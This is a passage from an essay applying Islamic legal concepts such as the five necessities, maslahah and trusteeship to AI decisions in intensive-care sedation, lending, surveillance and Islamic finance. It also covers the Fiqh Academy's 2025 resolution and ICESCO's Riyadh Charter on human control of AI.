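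| Rank | What happens without it | Classical examples | A comparable decision today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessities (*daruriyyat*) | Ordinary life breaks down | Food and shelter; retaliation for murder | Who gets the last intensive-care bed |
| Needs (*hajiyyat*) | Life goes on, but with hardship | Shorter prayers for travellers; paying now for goods to be delivered later | When a patient gets a routine appointment |
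| Embellishments (*tahsiniyyat*) | Life is less decent or pleasant | Cleanliness; table manners | Which pictures hang in the waiting room |

*Al-Maqasid al-Shari'ah* (2015) describes the five necessities as things whose destruction would bring chaos. *what are maqasid* (2025), on the website of the scholar Jasser Auda, adds honour as a sixth and compares the ranks to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

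When ranks conflict, al-Shatibi's rule is that the higher one prevails. He thought of necessities as the root, and of needs and embellishments as completing it, so a completion should not be insisted on if that would destroy the root. Avoiding filthy food is an embellishment, so a starving person may eat an animal that died unslaughtered. Trade is a necessity, and the ban on uncertainty in contracts completes it, but banning all uncertainty would end trade. By the same reasoning, a hospital that rejected an accurate diagnostic program because nobody could fully explain it might be sacrificing patients' lives for a full explanation, which only completes good care.

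The rule does not help when two necessities conflict. Many jurists read the list of five as a ranking with religion first, but some put life first. Neither ranking settles how to weigh a small risk to one necessity against a large risk to another.

### What is at stake and who should decide

The ranks are a good way to identify the decisions that deserve care. AbuTaleb and colleagues use a similar ranking when they say that life-threatening uses of AI need attention before convenience features. But the importance of a decision doesn't settle who should make it. An implanted defibrillator decides by itself whether to shock a patient's heart, because the patient could die before a cardiologist looked at the readings. Life is at stake and the decision has the highest rank, and both are reasons to leave it to the machine.

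Weapons raise the same difficulty. Din and Aslam hold that the protection of life requires a ban on lethal autonomous systems, which remove human moral judgement from decisions about killing. They quote the Syrian jurist Ibn Abidin (died 1836), who held that an act leading to unjust killing violates the law's objectives whatever its worldly benefits. But his principle applies to unjust killing by a soldier as much as by a machine. Someone who believed that an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians could also quote it to defend using one. The case for a ban needs a further reason, such as that nobody can appeal against his own death, and that reason does not come from the list of five goods.

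For life, lineage and property, the objectives mainly set a standard for results. If a machine protects somebody's savings better than an adviser does, the protection of property is a reason to use the machine. The intellect is different because part of what the law protects may be the activity of thinking, which nobody can do for somebody else. That is probably why arguments for keeping decisions with people rely so heavily on the intellect. Worship is similar, since it requires the worshipper's own intention.

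### From the intellect to a design rule

AbuTaleb and colleagues also start from the intellect when they derive a rule for engineers. Their derivation has four steps, counting the benefit that the rule secures, and each step adds something that the previous one did not contain.

The universal objective, protecting the intellect, gives the derivation its authority, because hardly any Muslim jurist would dispute it. But classical jurists were thinking mainly of wine, which takes away the ability to reason. A chatbot doesn't, so the objective applies to AI only if protecting the intellect includes exercising it. Al-Shatibi gives this reading some support, since he held that the law preserves each necessity both by establishing it and by preventing its loss, which means a ban on wine is not enough. However, his own examples of establishing the intellect were food, drink, clothing and shelter.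 Education and independent thought are sensible later additions.

The second step is an objective for the digital domain. AbuTaleb and colleagues credit the Tunisian jurist Ibn Ashur (died 1973) with developing the idea that each field of human activity has its own objectives. For generative AI, they suggest that systems should openly support people's moral reasoning and not deceptively replace it. The focus on moral reasoning is useful, since few people object to leaving arithmetic to a calculator. But the objective combines deception and replacement, and a system can replace someone's reasoning without deceiving them. For example, a program might announce that it will decide for its user and explain how, and the user might agree. The principle of protecting the intellect is not enough by itself to determine whether that is acceptable. Another author could begin from the same universal objective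 and conclude that AI should give people the most accurate answers available, because ignorance also damages the intellect.

The design rule is that a system should disclose its limits and send personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. An engineer can build this and an auditor can check it. Disclosure may not keep people thinking, though that would need testing. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that fluent answers make users reluctant to check them, but their evidence is thinner than they suggest. The one study they cite for this dates from 2019 and concerns people's willingness to trust computers with personal information.

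The referral to a scholar is harder to derive from the aim of protecting the intellect. A man who asks a mufti whether his divorce is valid does little more reasoning of his own than a man who asks a chatbot. Classical jurists generally expected ordinary people to follow a qualified scholar in such matters. The referral is justified because the scholar can defend the ruling and has to answer for it, but this reason comes from the argument about accountable authorship, so the derivation depends on a second, unstated premise.

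The last step is to identify the benefit that the rule secures. This is a useful check because jurists could reconsider a rule that benefited nobody. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that the public benefits when people use accessible tools, with less bias, to solve pressing social problems. A rule on disclosure and referral would probably have different benefits, namely sounder guidance and more careful users. It might also make the tool less accessible to someone who lives far from any scholar. The objectives can inform the decision about whether the benefits justify that loss of access, but they do not weigh the benefits against the harms.

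### Does relying on machines damage the intellect?

Din and Aslam use the protection of the intellect to argue against manipulation, including deepfakes, misinformation and addictive content. Thaib, Andriyaldi and Rosita (2025), in *The Interface of Maqashid al-Shariah with Human Cognitive Capacity and AI Innovation*, use it to limit what people delegate to AI. They argue that the law protects the quality and freedom of thought as well as the brain's ability to function. They conclude that AI may find references and compare jurists' opinions, but should not take over consultation, ijtihad or decision-making in Muslim communities.

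Their main argument is that religious obligation depends on reason and will, so people who surrender moral decisions to technology risk undermining that obligation. But obligation depends on having reason, whether or not a person uses it. A man who lets a program decide which of his poor relatives to support still has his reason, so he remains under obligation and answers for what happens to the relatives who get nothing. Delegating the choice may, however, make him worse at fulfilling his obligation if, after some years, he no longer knows what any of his relatives need.

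Thaib and colleagues worked entirely from existing literature and offer no measurements to show whether this happens. AbuTaleb and colleagues ask whether children might depend on AI tutors and think less independently as a result. Even if this does happen, the remedy would be regular practice, which doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. Airline pilots keep up their skill by landing by hand some of the time, although the autopilot flies most of the route. A court could likewise ask its judges to decide some of their cases without software.

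The argument is stronger where thinking is the purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother, and then sends the message it drafted, has skipped the thinking that mattered, even if the message is good. Consultation can be like this too. If a mosque committee lets a program choose the new imam, he may be competent, but the members never find out what the others hoped for.

Many of these decisions are private or local, unlike the decisions about sentencing, lending and medical treatment that worry most writers on AI. A defendant wants the right sentence, and it helps him little that a judge used her intellect to reach the wrong one. In such cases, the protection of the intellect supports keeping judges who can notice a machine's mistakes, but not having them decide every case unaided.

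### Sedation in intensive care

Hehsan (2026), in *An Islamic ethical framework for artificial intelligence and sedation in critical care*, applies the five goods to medicine in more detail, linking each to a decision about sedation that software can help with. Patients on ventilators often need sedation, and too little or too much can lengthen their stay and harm them afterwards. Software can predict the right dose, adjust the infusion, warn of delirium and estimate when a patient is ready to come off the drugs.

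To protect religion, the software proposes breaks in sedation at prayer times if the patient is stable. To protect life, it recommends immediate sedation for a dangerously agitated patient with severe respiratory failure, but the clinician may override it if the patient's low blood pressure is life-threatening. To protect the intellect, it flags sedation that has lasted more than 72 hours and prompts the staff to discuss a lighter dose. To protect lineage, it chooses drugs less likely to harm a fetus, and to protect property, it shortens the stay to reduce the cost.

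Hehsan lists religion first, but he allows necessity to suspend some ritual duties when a patient's life is in danger. These positions are consistent because the wrong dose can kill a patient, whereas missing a prayer does not destroy his religion.

Hehsan lets clinicians override the software's recommendations about sedation. In one scenario, the software recommends deep sedation because the patient is breathing against the ventilator. The clinician keeps the sedation lighter so the patient is sometimes alert for his spiritual needs, unless this would be medically unsafe. In another, it recommends a long infusion of midazolam, a sedative, for an elderly patient who is unlikely to recover. The clinician switches to opioids so the patient can think clearly enough for final acts of worship. The staff must also consult the family before any irreversible decision about sedation. Hehsan gives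 clinicians this authority over the software because they hold a double trust: to protect life and relieve suffering, and to make sure the system is transparent, validated and accountable.

Some of these overrides would be unnecessary with better software. In Hehsan's table, the system picks the safer drug for a pregnant patient, while in one of his scenarios it picks the wrong one and the clinician has to correct it. A hospital could program in pregnancy and prayer times without giving the clinician any new authority. It could not so easily program in how much discomfort or medical risk a particular patient would accept to be awake with his family. Somebody has to ask him or his family, and this is a better reason for keeping a person involved than the general importance of life. The five goods do not require a doctor to approve each small change in the infusion rate, and one of the systems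 Hehsan describes makes such changes by itself.

The framework is conceptual, and Hehsan reports no trial on patients. It also depends on staff using their power to override. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* reports a related concern that when software predicts an incapacitated patient's wishes, clinical teams may treat a probability as conclusive.

### Can the objectives support opposite verdicts?

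Hehsan knows which patient he is trying to help, but the objectives give less guidance when a technology protects some people and endangers others, as facial recognition does. Police who want to use it to find missing children can appeal to the protection of life, while opponents who fear persecution like that of the Uyghurs can appeal to the protection of both life and religion. Life and religion are both necessities, so al-Shatibi's rule about ranks does not settle the dispute. AbuTaleb and colleagues leave scholars to determine which option would do less harm.

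Because of this looseness, critics of the whole approach complain that the maqasid are subjective and open to manipulation, that jurists have used them to make political power look legitimate, and that the resulting decisions lack a rigorous method, according to *A scientometric study of Maqasid al-shariah research*. The complaint is partly fair, since a ministry that wants more cameras can always find an objective they serve. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* notes that the lack of a supreme legal authority and different readings of the texts have already led to contradictory answers in bioethics.

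One reply is that critics expect the wrong thing from the objectives. *Islamic Perspectives on Polygenic Testing and Selection of IVF Embryos* describes the legal maxims as the tool and method of jurisprudence and the maqasid as its destination. On this view, the maxims should settle what the objectives leave open, but in this case they don't. One maxim is that preventing harm comes before securing a benefit. It favours a ban if finding a lost child counts as a benefit, but not if failing to find her counts as a harm, which is how her parents would see it.

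Al-Ghazali set a stricter safeguard in *al-Mustasfa*, where he defined benefit, by refusing to base a ruling on a need or an embellishment unless a specific text supported it. This keeps people from inventing benefits, but it does little to settle the dispute over cameras, since both sides appeal to necessities.

A better reply is to ask a narrower question. Searching a railway station's recordings for one missing girl, with a judge's permission and a duty to delete the results, helps protect life at little risk to anybody. Finding her does not require scanning every face outside a mosque. The same objectives therefore support the first use and count against the second. They also give a reason to have a person authorize each search, because a judge can refuse one that the police want for other purposes. The answer still depends on facts outside the objectives, such as whether the police delete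 the images and whether the judge is independent of the ministry.

### Law, ethics and familiar principles

A different objection is that jurists developed the maqasid for law, not ethics. Ali and colleagues therefore prefer Taha Abderrahmane's philosophy of trusteeship. They think data-driven AI calls for a change of worldview that rulings alone cannot bring about. A company could follow every rule jurists derived from the five goods and still see its users only as a source of data to sell.

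*Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care* rejects such a sharp division. It treats Islamic legal theory as an ethical discourse about right and wrong conduct, in which specific texts come first but give only limited guidance on new problems. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept part of the objection, saying that jurisprudence expresses only part of Islamic ethics and that reducing ethics to law leaves out intention, character and spiritual excellence. A legal origin is not a serious handicap for the narrower question of who may delegate a decision to whom, since jurists had been thinking about agents and deputies for centuries.

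Dabbagh, Mirdamadi and Ajani (2023), in *Approaches to Muslim Biomedical Ethics*, raise a deeper problem with the maqasid approach, which they place among those that look for moral answers only within the legal tradition. They argue that its followers believe both that acts are good because the law commands them and that the law commands them because they are good. If the second belief is true, there is a standard of goodness outside the law, and people could use it to criticise rulings. A defender could reply, following al-Shatibi, that jurists find the objectives by induction from a great many rulings, so the objectives summarise the law and do not stand outside it. This induction supports the general goods fairly well, but it gives weaker support to an objective for chatbots, because there are no classical rulings on chatbots to generalise from.

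Another, more practical complaint is that many papers simply match the five goods with existing worries. Din and Aslam put misinformation under the intellect, fertility technology under lineage and credit scoring under property. They then recommend audits, ethics councils and training. Dabbagh and colleagues report that some writers consider the maqasid compatible with the four standard principles of secular bioethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse*, add honour as a sixth protected good. Their recommendations are much the same as those a secular campaigner against deepfakes could make: stronger governance, better digital literacy, and laws that recognise damage to reputation and mental health.

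Agreeing with other people is acceptable, and a Muslim who distrusts imported principles may accept a rule more readily when it comes with reasons from her own tradition. Adding honour is also reasonable, because Auda's website already counts it among the necessities. AbuTaleb and colleagues go further and speak of protecting dignity and the environment. But each addition makes it easier for an author to find an objective that supports a conclusion they had already reached.

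One way to test the approach is to look for a requirement that the familiar principles would probably miss. Hehsan's breaks in sedation at prayer times are the best candidate. A secular hospital might arrive at the same schedule by respecting the patient's wishes, but only if someone had asked about prayer before sedating him.

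## Maslahah: when public benefit permits algorithmic decisions

A loan officer may refuse a market trader solely because she has never had a bank account and so has no credit history. Software that checks how regularly she pays her phone and electricity bills might approve her. Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Finance*, count this kind of lending among the benefits that justify using AI in Islamic banks. They quote 'Uqail, who observes that harm may come "from both its use and its non-use". People who argue from amanah usually consider only the harm from using AI.

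The case for the software rests on *maslahah*, or recognised benefit. How much *maslahah* permits depends on how strong a benefit must be before a jurist may rely on it, and jurists disagree widely about this.

### Benefit as a ground for a ruling

Jurists divide benefits into those the texts support, those they rule out and those they don't address (*maslahah mursalah*). The standard example of the second kind comes from Muslim Spain, where a ruler broke his Ramadan fast by having sex during the day. The usual first penance is to free a slave, but the jurist Yahya ibn Yahya told him to fast for two months instead, because freeing a slave would cost a rich man too little to deter him. Al-Ghazali thought this reasoning illegitimate, however sensible, because it replaced a penance already laid down in the texts.

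Most benefits of AI belong to the category on which the revealed texts are silent, and al-Ghazali set a strict test for those. In *al-Mustasfa*, he accepted such a benefit if it was necessary, certain (or very nearly so) and general, meaning that it concerned the whole Muslim community. His example is an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives. If the defenders hold their fire, the enemy will overrun the country and kill its people, then the captives. If they shoot, they will kill innocent captives, which no text permits. Al-Ghazali allowed them to shoot because the law aims to minimize killing and the captives would die either way.

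He then changed the example to show what each condition excludes. If the enemy holds a fortress and uses a captive as a shield, the defenders may not shoot, because they can do without the fortress. If a boat will sink unless the passengers throw one person overboard, they may not do so, because this would save only a handful of people and not the community. The defenders also may not shoot if an enemy victory is merely possible.

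Al-Ghazali also opposed letting officials beat a theft suspect into confessing, which he said Malik (died 795), the founder of the Maliki school, had allowed. A beating might recover the stolen goods, but the suspect might be innocent, and al-Ghazali thought it better to spare a guilty man than to beat an innocent one. The same reasoning would count against detaining people on the basis of software that rates them as likely offenders, since a rating gives only a probability.

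Later jurists disagreed about how widely the test applies. Taj al-Din al-Subki (died 1370) held that a benefit meeting al-Ghazali's three conditions is conclusive, but that other benefits might still be reasons for a ruling. This fits the example well, since the defenders needed an overwhelming reason because they were about to kill innocent people. A shopkeeper who lets software sort her invoices harms nobody, so she doesn't need to show that it will save the community.

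Al-Shatibi set less strict conditions for accepting a benefit. It had to agree with the law's objectives and contradict none of its principles, concern matters whose reasons people can understand (which excludes most worship), and either protect a necessity or relieve hardship. One of his examples is an exception to the ordinary rule on trusts, under which a dyer, as a trustee, would owe nothing if a customer's cloth disappeared through no fault of his. The early caliphs made craftsmen pay anyway, because people needed their services and could not tell whether a loss was genuine. On the same ground, a state could make banks pay for their software's mistakes without proof of fault. Maslahah can therefore justify making people more responsible for algorithmic decisions, as well as permitting those decisions.

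The Hanbali jurist al-Tufi (died 1316) went furthest, holding that in dealings between people a benefit could override a conflicting text. Most jurists rejected this. The Syrian scholar al-Buti (died 2013) was more cautious and wanted jurists to consider how necessary a benefit is, how many people it reaches and how certain it is. These are al-Ghazali's three properties, but al-Buti uses them to compare one benefit with another, so a modest and uncertain benefit still counts.

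Writers on AI mostly apply a test close to al-Shatibi's, and often only its first part. Zulkepli and colleagues describe al-Buti's criteria, but in discussing AI they argue that whatever yields a benefit is generally permissible, and that credit scoring, investment software and automated insurance claims all serve the law's objectives. They don't estimate how certain these benefits are or use al-Buti's criteria to compare them. Almost none of the uses they recommend would pass al-Ghazali's test, since survival doesn't depend on services such as investment software.

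On al-Subki's reading, that is no objection as long as the software takes nothing from anybody. Lending is a harder case. Muhammad Zulkepli also led the study of legal capacity and automated transactions discussed earlier. In it, Zulkepli and colleagues cite research that found persistent geographic bias against rural entrepreneurs when lenders used data from social media and online shopping. They also cite a warning that scores based on phone data could penalise women's small factories, which leave few digital records. The market trader may get her loan while a village seamstress loses hers. Showing that the software serves the protection of property does not settle whether that exchange is fair.

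### Weighing benefits against harms

For cases like this, jurists have the weighing method, muwazanat. AbuTaleb and colleagues describe three situations in which they might need it.

Sometimes two benefits compete, as when a Muslim school can afford personalised tutoring software or a tool that helps preserve Arabic, but not both. AbuTaleb and colleagues would have the school put the obligatory before the recommended and prefer the benefit that reaches more people. They add that communal duties generally come before individual ones when resources are short, although many classical jurists ranked individual duties first.

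At other times every option does harm, and the jurist looks for the least harmful. The precedent is Muhammad's decision not to rebuild the Ka'ba on its original foundations. He would have preferred to rebuild it, but feared that doing so would disturb the faith of recent converts.

Most often, the same technology produces inseparable benefits and harms. The model for such cases is Qur'an 2:219, which says that wine and gambling have some benefit for people but that their sin is greater. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply this verse to the algorithms that select what people see on social media. These algorithms connect Muslims with distant scholars, but they also encourage addiction and spread misinformation about Islam.

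They set five conditions for doing any of this properly. The right-hand column below applies each condition to the lending software.

| Condition | What the jurist has to do | A question about the lending software |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and maxims | Identify which of the law's objectives are at stake and which maxims apply | Does it protect property, and whose? |
| Verifying the effective cause (*tahqiq al-manat*) | Check whether the new thing really belongs in the classical category | Is it a tool like a pair of scales, or does it make judgements that nobody gave it? |
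| Understanding reality (*fiqh al-waqi'*) | Learn how the technology works and what it does to people | How many good borrowers does it refuse, and where do they live? |
| Considering consequences (*i'tibar al-ma'alat*) | Look past the immediate result | Will people without phones lose access to credit altogether? |
| Priorities (*fiqh al-awlawiyyat*) | Rank issues by reach, severity, certainty and the available alternatives | Could trained loan officers do the same job without the software? |

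Most writers on AI probably fail to meet the third condition. To answer the question about good borrowers, a bank would have to lend to some applicants its software had refused and see whether they repaid. Neither of the articles led by Zulkepli reports such a test.

The maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefit belongs to the first condition. AbuTaleb and colleagues give the example of a program that would improve children's education but might expose them to harmful content, and conclude that preventing the exposure takes priority. If jurists applied the maxim to every harm, however small, they could not weigh harms against benefits and would have to forbid cars. Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam (died 1262), who wrote the best-known classical work on benefits and harms, cited the verse on wine to show that jurists should avoid a harm that is greater than the benefit. When the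 benefit is greater, he held that people should secure it and accept the harm. On his account, jurists would first compare the size of the harm and the benefit, so a small risk to pupils would not automatically outweigh a large gain in their education.

Blocking the means to harm (*sadd al-dhara'i'*) comes under the fourth condition. It lets a jurist forbid something harmless in itself because of what it leads to, and AbuTaleb and colleagues extend it to harms that are neither immediate nor certain. The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi (died 1285) recorded agreement that digging a well in a public road is forbidden and that growing grapes is allowed, although some growers will make wine. The disputed cases lie between these two, as most uses of AI probably do. If an uncertain harm is enough to block a use, the method strongly favours caution, particularly since AbuTaleb and colleagues' rules of priority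 discount speculative benefits but include no similar discount for speculative harms.

Jurists may not use public benefit to justify anything that Islamic law clearly forbids. An investment program might earn more by placing its clients' idle cash overnight in an account that pays interest, but no amount of profit would make this permissible. This rule is easy to apply to interest, which nearly all jurists forbid, but harder to apply to *gharar*, excessive uncertainty in a contract, because people must first decide how much uncertainty is excessive. Zulkepli and colleagues warn that a financing decision nobody can explain may itself introduce gharar. If they are right about a particular system, its benefits cannot justify using it, so calling a system "opaque" can settle the dispute before anyone weighs those benefits.

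### What the Fiqh Academy permitted

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took a more permissive approach in Resolution 258, which it adopted at its session in Doha on 4–8 May 2025. The resolution describes AI as a technology with numerous benefits and some potential harms. It then makes permissibility (*ibahah*) the default for developing and using it, on six conditions:

1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes of the AI are lawful.
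2. It brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use is honest, properly documented and transparent.

If AI is permissible by default, its opponents have to show that a particular use breaks one of the conditions. By contrast, a jurist who relies on a benefit to justify something new has to show that the benefit is strong enough. Maslahah still matters under the default, but only as the second condition. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy does not say how large, certain or general the benefit must be, and it does not appear to use al-Ghazali's test.

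The conditions are broad enough to conflict. A ministry could cite national security to defend a surveillance system that critics oppose on grounds of private rights and freedoms. The resolution does not rank the two, so a court or jurist would still have to weigh them.

The English text mentions neither amanah nor khilafah, and none of its conditions requires a person to approve, supervise or be able to reverse what a system decides. A loan program with lawful funding, good documentation and fair results could meet all six conditions even if nobody at the bank could overturn a refusal. The council did care who answers for AI, since it also recommended a study of legal personality. But a Muslim who believes that Islamic law requires human oversight of every consequential decision cannot cite this resolution as support. She could argue that particular rights, such as a defendant's right to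 a hearing, require a person, and that the fourth condition protects those rights.

The default makes AI lawful to build and use, but the need for consent also limits what it permits. Zulkepli and colleagues quote a maxim that nobody may deal with another person's property without permission, and they use it to require consent for collecting personal data. The maxim applies equally to a program that trades with someone else's savings. A bank that relies on Resolution 258 may own such a program, but it needs the client's permission to use it on the client's account.

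### Human control in the Riyadh Charter

The council also had the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic world to consider at the same session. Its sponsors are the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body based in Rabat, and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). ICESCO's *At the Global AI Summit* (2024) announced the launch that September and described the Charter's aim as developing AI in line with the values and ethics of the Islamic world. According to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), 53 member states approved it unanimously at a meeting in Tunisia.

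ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a booklet for a conference of education ministers, comes closer than the resolution to requiring human authority. Its governance principles include human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and redress and compensation for the harm they cause. Its design principles cover dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity. Under its conduct principles, developers and users should be wise, responsible, competent and reliable. Some general principles, such as precaution, apply throughout. The Charter also proposes a standard of "truth and authenticity" for AI, which is meant to be more demanding than transparency.

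These principles mention neither amanah nor khilafah. The booklet makes general appeals to Islamic values and identity, and says its models include the Asilomar principles, the Montreal declaration and the OECD and UNESCO guidelines. Such documents commonly call for human control, so its inclusion here does not show that ICESCO derived it from amanah. ICESCO says the governance principles keep AI accountable to human needs and objectives. A government could achieve that by controlling the system as a whole, without having an official decide each case.

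The wording had changed somewhat by 15 December 2025, when ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to put the Charter into practice. ICESCO (2025) summarised the Charter's principles under seven headings, which cover fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, "humanity", and benefits to society and the environment. These closely follow SDAIA's own principles for Saudi Arabia. Human control is not among the headings, though "humanity" or "accountability" may include it.

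The journal version of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) claims in its abstract that the Fiqh Academy's session recognised the Charter as a moral and strategic compass. Resolution 258 does list the Charter among the documents that the council reviewed. If the final text kept the principle of human control, the jurists reviewed it but did not make it one of their conditions. They may have thought it was a matter for governments, or that the condition on rights already covered it. The best-known body of jurists has permitted AI without mentioning human control, although 53 states have endorsed a charter that its sponsor describes as requiring it.

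### Automated decisions in Islamic finance

Islamic finance is the clearest example of how the permission works, because its software already makes decisions and its contracts have strict rules about who may make them. Islamic banks and funds avoid interest (*riba*), gharar and gambling (*maysir*), and each bank has a Shariah committee or board of scholars that approves its products. The articles led by Zulkepli treat the three main uses as follows.

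| Use | What the system decides alone | Benefit claimed | Main conditions | Missing capacity and intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading and rebalancing | What to sell and when, sometimes without an instruction from the client | Protection of wealth, fewer human errors | A responsible person or institution, the client's informed consent, clear limits on use, continuous Shariah audits | The trade counts as the act of the people who design, own or use the system |
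| Robo-advisers | Which halal investments suit a client and how to spread the money | Wider access to halal investment, lower risk | Transparency about assumptions, explanations that a Shariah board can check | The system is a means to a human end |
| Shariah screening | Which investments or contract clauses to filter out or flag | Constant monitoring, more consistent compliance | Scholars supervise and keep the rulings | Software may assist but cannot do ijtihad |

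Automated trading causes the most legal difficulty. A system may sell a client's shares without the client's instruction because it predicts that the market will fall. Zulkepli and colleagues note that a system that learns from new data may go beyond what the client originally authorised. They consider treating it like a child who trades with a guardian's approval. They reject the comparison because a child is a human being who will grow into full responsibility and AI will not, and they prefer to call the system a tool.

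If the software is only a tool, the problem of capacity is solved fairly neatly, because the parties are the bank and its client, and both have capacity. Zulkepli and colleagues cite standards from AAOIFI, a Bahrain-based body that sets rules for Islamic finance, which require an agent and the parties to a currency trade to have legal capacity. (Their footnotes attribute both clauses to AAOIFI's standard on a different contract.) Malaysia's central bank likewise requires the parties to a common form of Islamic financing to be natural persons or legal entities with capacity. Zulkepli and colleagues acknowledge that the standards give no guidance on systems that learn and act by themselves.

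Intention is a harder problem, because nobody may have known about a particular sale until it was over. Most classical schools of law accept a sale by conduct, in which a buyer takes the bread and leaves the money without either side speaking. On that basis, an owner can sell a drink through a vending machine while he is asleep, because he showed that he was willing to sell when he filled it and set the price. A trading program is similar as long as somebody has fixed the terms on which it may sell, but not when it works out new terms for itself.

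Jurists have rules about people who sell what they have no authority to sell. In a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, Muhammad gave a man named Urwa a dinar to buy a sheep. Urwa bought two with it, sold one for a dinar and returned with a sheep and the dinar, and Muhammad asked God to bless his trading. Hanafis and Malikis concluded that an unauthorised sale takes effect if the owner approves it, while Shafi'is mostly held it void. A bank whose software exceeds a client's instructions would be in Urwa's position. On the Hanafi view, the client could approve or reject the trade, but prices may have changed before the bank asks him.

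Zulkepli and colleagues also give two examples of what can go wrong, neither from an Islamic institution. In 2012 a software error at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. In 2021 the property company Zillow lost over 500 million dollars after its pricing software led it to overpay for houses. They use these losses to argue for stronger safeguards, including methods for explaining a model's outputs. An explanation might have helped Zillow's managers notice that the prices were wrong, but Knight's managers needed a way to stop the program.

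Zulkepli and colleagues argue differently about robo-advisers. They mention Wahed Invest, whose software filters investments by Islamic rules and adjusts clients' portfolios as it forecasts the market. They classify such software as a *wasilah*, a means, and apply the maxim that a means takes the ruling of its end. Circulating wealth and investing fairly are good ends, so software that serves them is good too. This argument avoids the question of intention, because a means does not need intentions. But it does not show that the software works, because the maxim assumes that the means actually leads to the end. Software that recommends risky investments to a pensioner may impoverish her.

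The two articles also raise a problem with how these systems learn. A model trained on data from ordinary banks may carry over assumptions from interest-based lending, even if the final contract contains no interest. A model that looks only for large gains in volatile markets may come close to gambling. A client who checked that every company in her portfolio was halal would not see either fault.

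The safest of the three uses is the part of Shariah screening that applies fixed numerical limits. AAOIFI's standard on shares lets people invest in a company whose main business is lawful if, among other conditions, its interest-bearing debt is no more than 30 per cent of its market value and its forbidden income is no more than 5 per cent of its total income. Jurists debated and settled these figures, so a program that checks 5,000 companies against them only does the arithmetic needed to apply their decision. Checking contracts for excessive uncertainty is different, because jurists have set no percentage for it. If software passes a clause that a scholar would have rejected, nobody with the necessary learning has judged that clause.

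*Kajian Awal Terhadap Isu-Isu Syariah Berkaitan Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) dalam Kewangan Islam*, another Malaysian study, also questions whether AI may complete transactions as people's representative. According to Zulkepli and colleagues, no dedicated Shariah standard yet regulates AI in Islamic finance. For now, each bank's committee has to decide how much of this to allow.

### What committee members think

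There is a little evidence about these committees. In *AI Applications for Fiqh Rulings in Islamic Banks*, Abdullah, Shaharuddin and colleagues (2024) interviewed a focus group of ten committee members from different Islamic banks in Malaysia and asked whether they would use AI assistants when preparing rulings on banking products. Several of the members also sat on national advisory councils.

The members were generally enthusiastic about AI. They expected it to find references faster and to simulate the effects of a ruling on different groups, and one said he would use it whether or not his colleagues did. They worried about errors, missing sources and how well the software understood Arabic texts. All ten agreed that AI is not expected to do ijtihad. One said it would probably be most useful for understanding texts, and next for the law's objectives, but could offer only clues about present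 realities and the consequences of a ruling. Another wanted programmers to turn the objectives into numbers so that a system could check rulings against them.

A sample of ten people cannot represent a profession, and Abdullah and colleagues say that a larger one might produce other findings. Some of the preliminary questions also invited agreement, such as whether members agreed that "we have to embrace AI technological innovations". Abdullah and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2023, so the members were judging much weaker systems than those of 2026. In his doctoral thesis, *Applications and Shari'ah Committee Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdullah (2024) also reports broad acceptance.

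Later authors have drawn conclusions that the interviews can't support. Zulkepli and colleagues cite them as evidence that committee members consider AI a permissible way to improve financial inclusion and risk management. But the prepared questions were about the members' own work on rulings, and the interviewers did not ask the ten members whether software should trade or lend by itself.

### Does the permission conflict with the trust?

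A supporter of automation can argue that these permissions respect the trust, because a person set the terms beforehand and the machine only carries them out. This is plainly right for some decisions. Suppose a client asks her bank to keep 60 per cent of her savings in shares and the rest in *sukuk*, certificates that pay their holders from an underlying asset instead of interest. When share prices rise, the software sells enough shares to restore that split, applying a judgement she has already made. Al-Marghinani similarly let a substitute close a deal once the agent had fixed the price.

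Most clients give vaguer instructions. If a client asks only for steady growth at moderate risk, she relies on the bank's judgement to choose each trade, and the bank relies on its software. This can still fit the trust if she knows about the arrangement and the bank has tested the system, but her terms must be definite enough for someone to tell when the software has broken them. For example, she could set a maximum loss or list forbidden investments. An instruction to act in her best interests is too vague, because almost any trade could satisfy it at the time.

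The argument also depends on who sets the terms. In investment, the owner of the money does, but in lending, the bank sets them and the applicant has to live with the result. She has no general right to the bank's money, so the bank may choose its criteria, but it cannot say that she entrusted the decision to its software. With *zakat*, the obligatory alms, the most important terms come from the Qur'an, which lists eight classes of people who may receive it (9:60). Zulkepli and colleagues expect AI to improve its distribution by predicting where it will do the most good. A program could reasonably choose among eligible families, but it could not add a ninth class, even if its forecasts showed a greater benefit there.

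Setting terms in advance may protect clients better than having a person approve each decision. Knight Capital's orders went out within about 45 minutes, too quickly for anyone to review them one by one. A limit that halted trading after a certain loss would have kept more human authority over the outcome than an employee clicking "approve" thousands of times. The permission therefore conflicts with the view that every consequential decision needs its own deliberate human choice, but not with the narrower requirement that people control the system, check its results and can stop it.

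A real conflict arises when someone uses a benefit to override the terms. Suppose the bank's manager discovers that the software would earn far more for the client if it ignored her limit on losses. He may be right, and the extra money would benefit her. But the limit is hers, so he may not ignore it, though the expected profit is a good reason to ask her to change it. A government that overrode people's terms for the public good would need a stronger reason than profit. Al-Ghazali's strict test deserves more attention than writers on AI have given it in such cases, where somebody loses a right without agreeing to it.

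## Fatwas by AI: the arguments applied to one kind of decision

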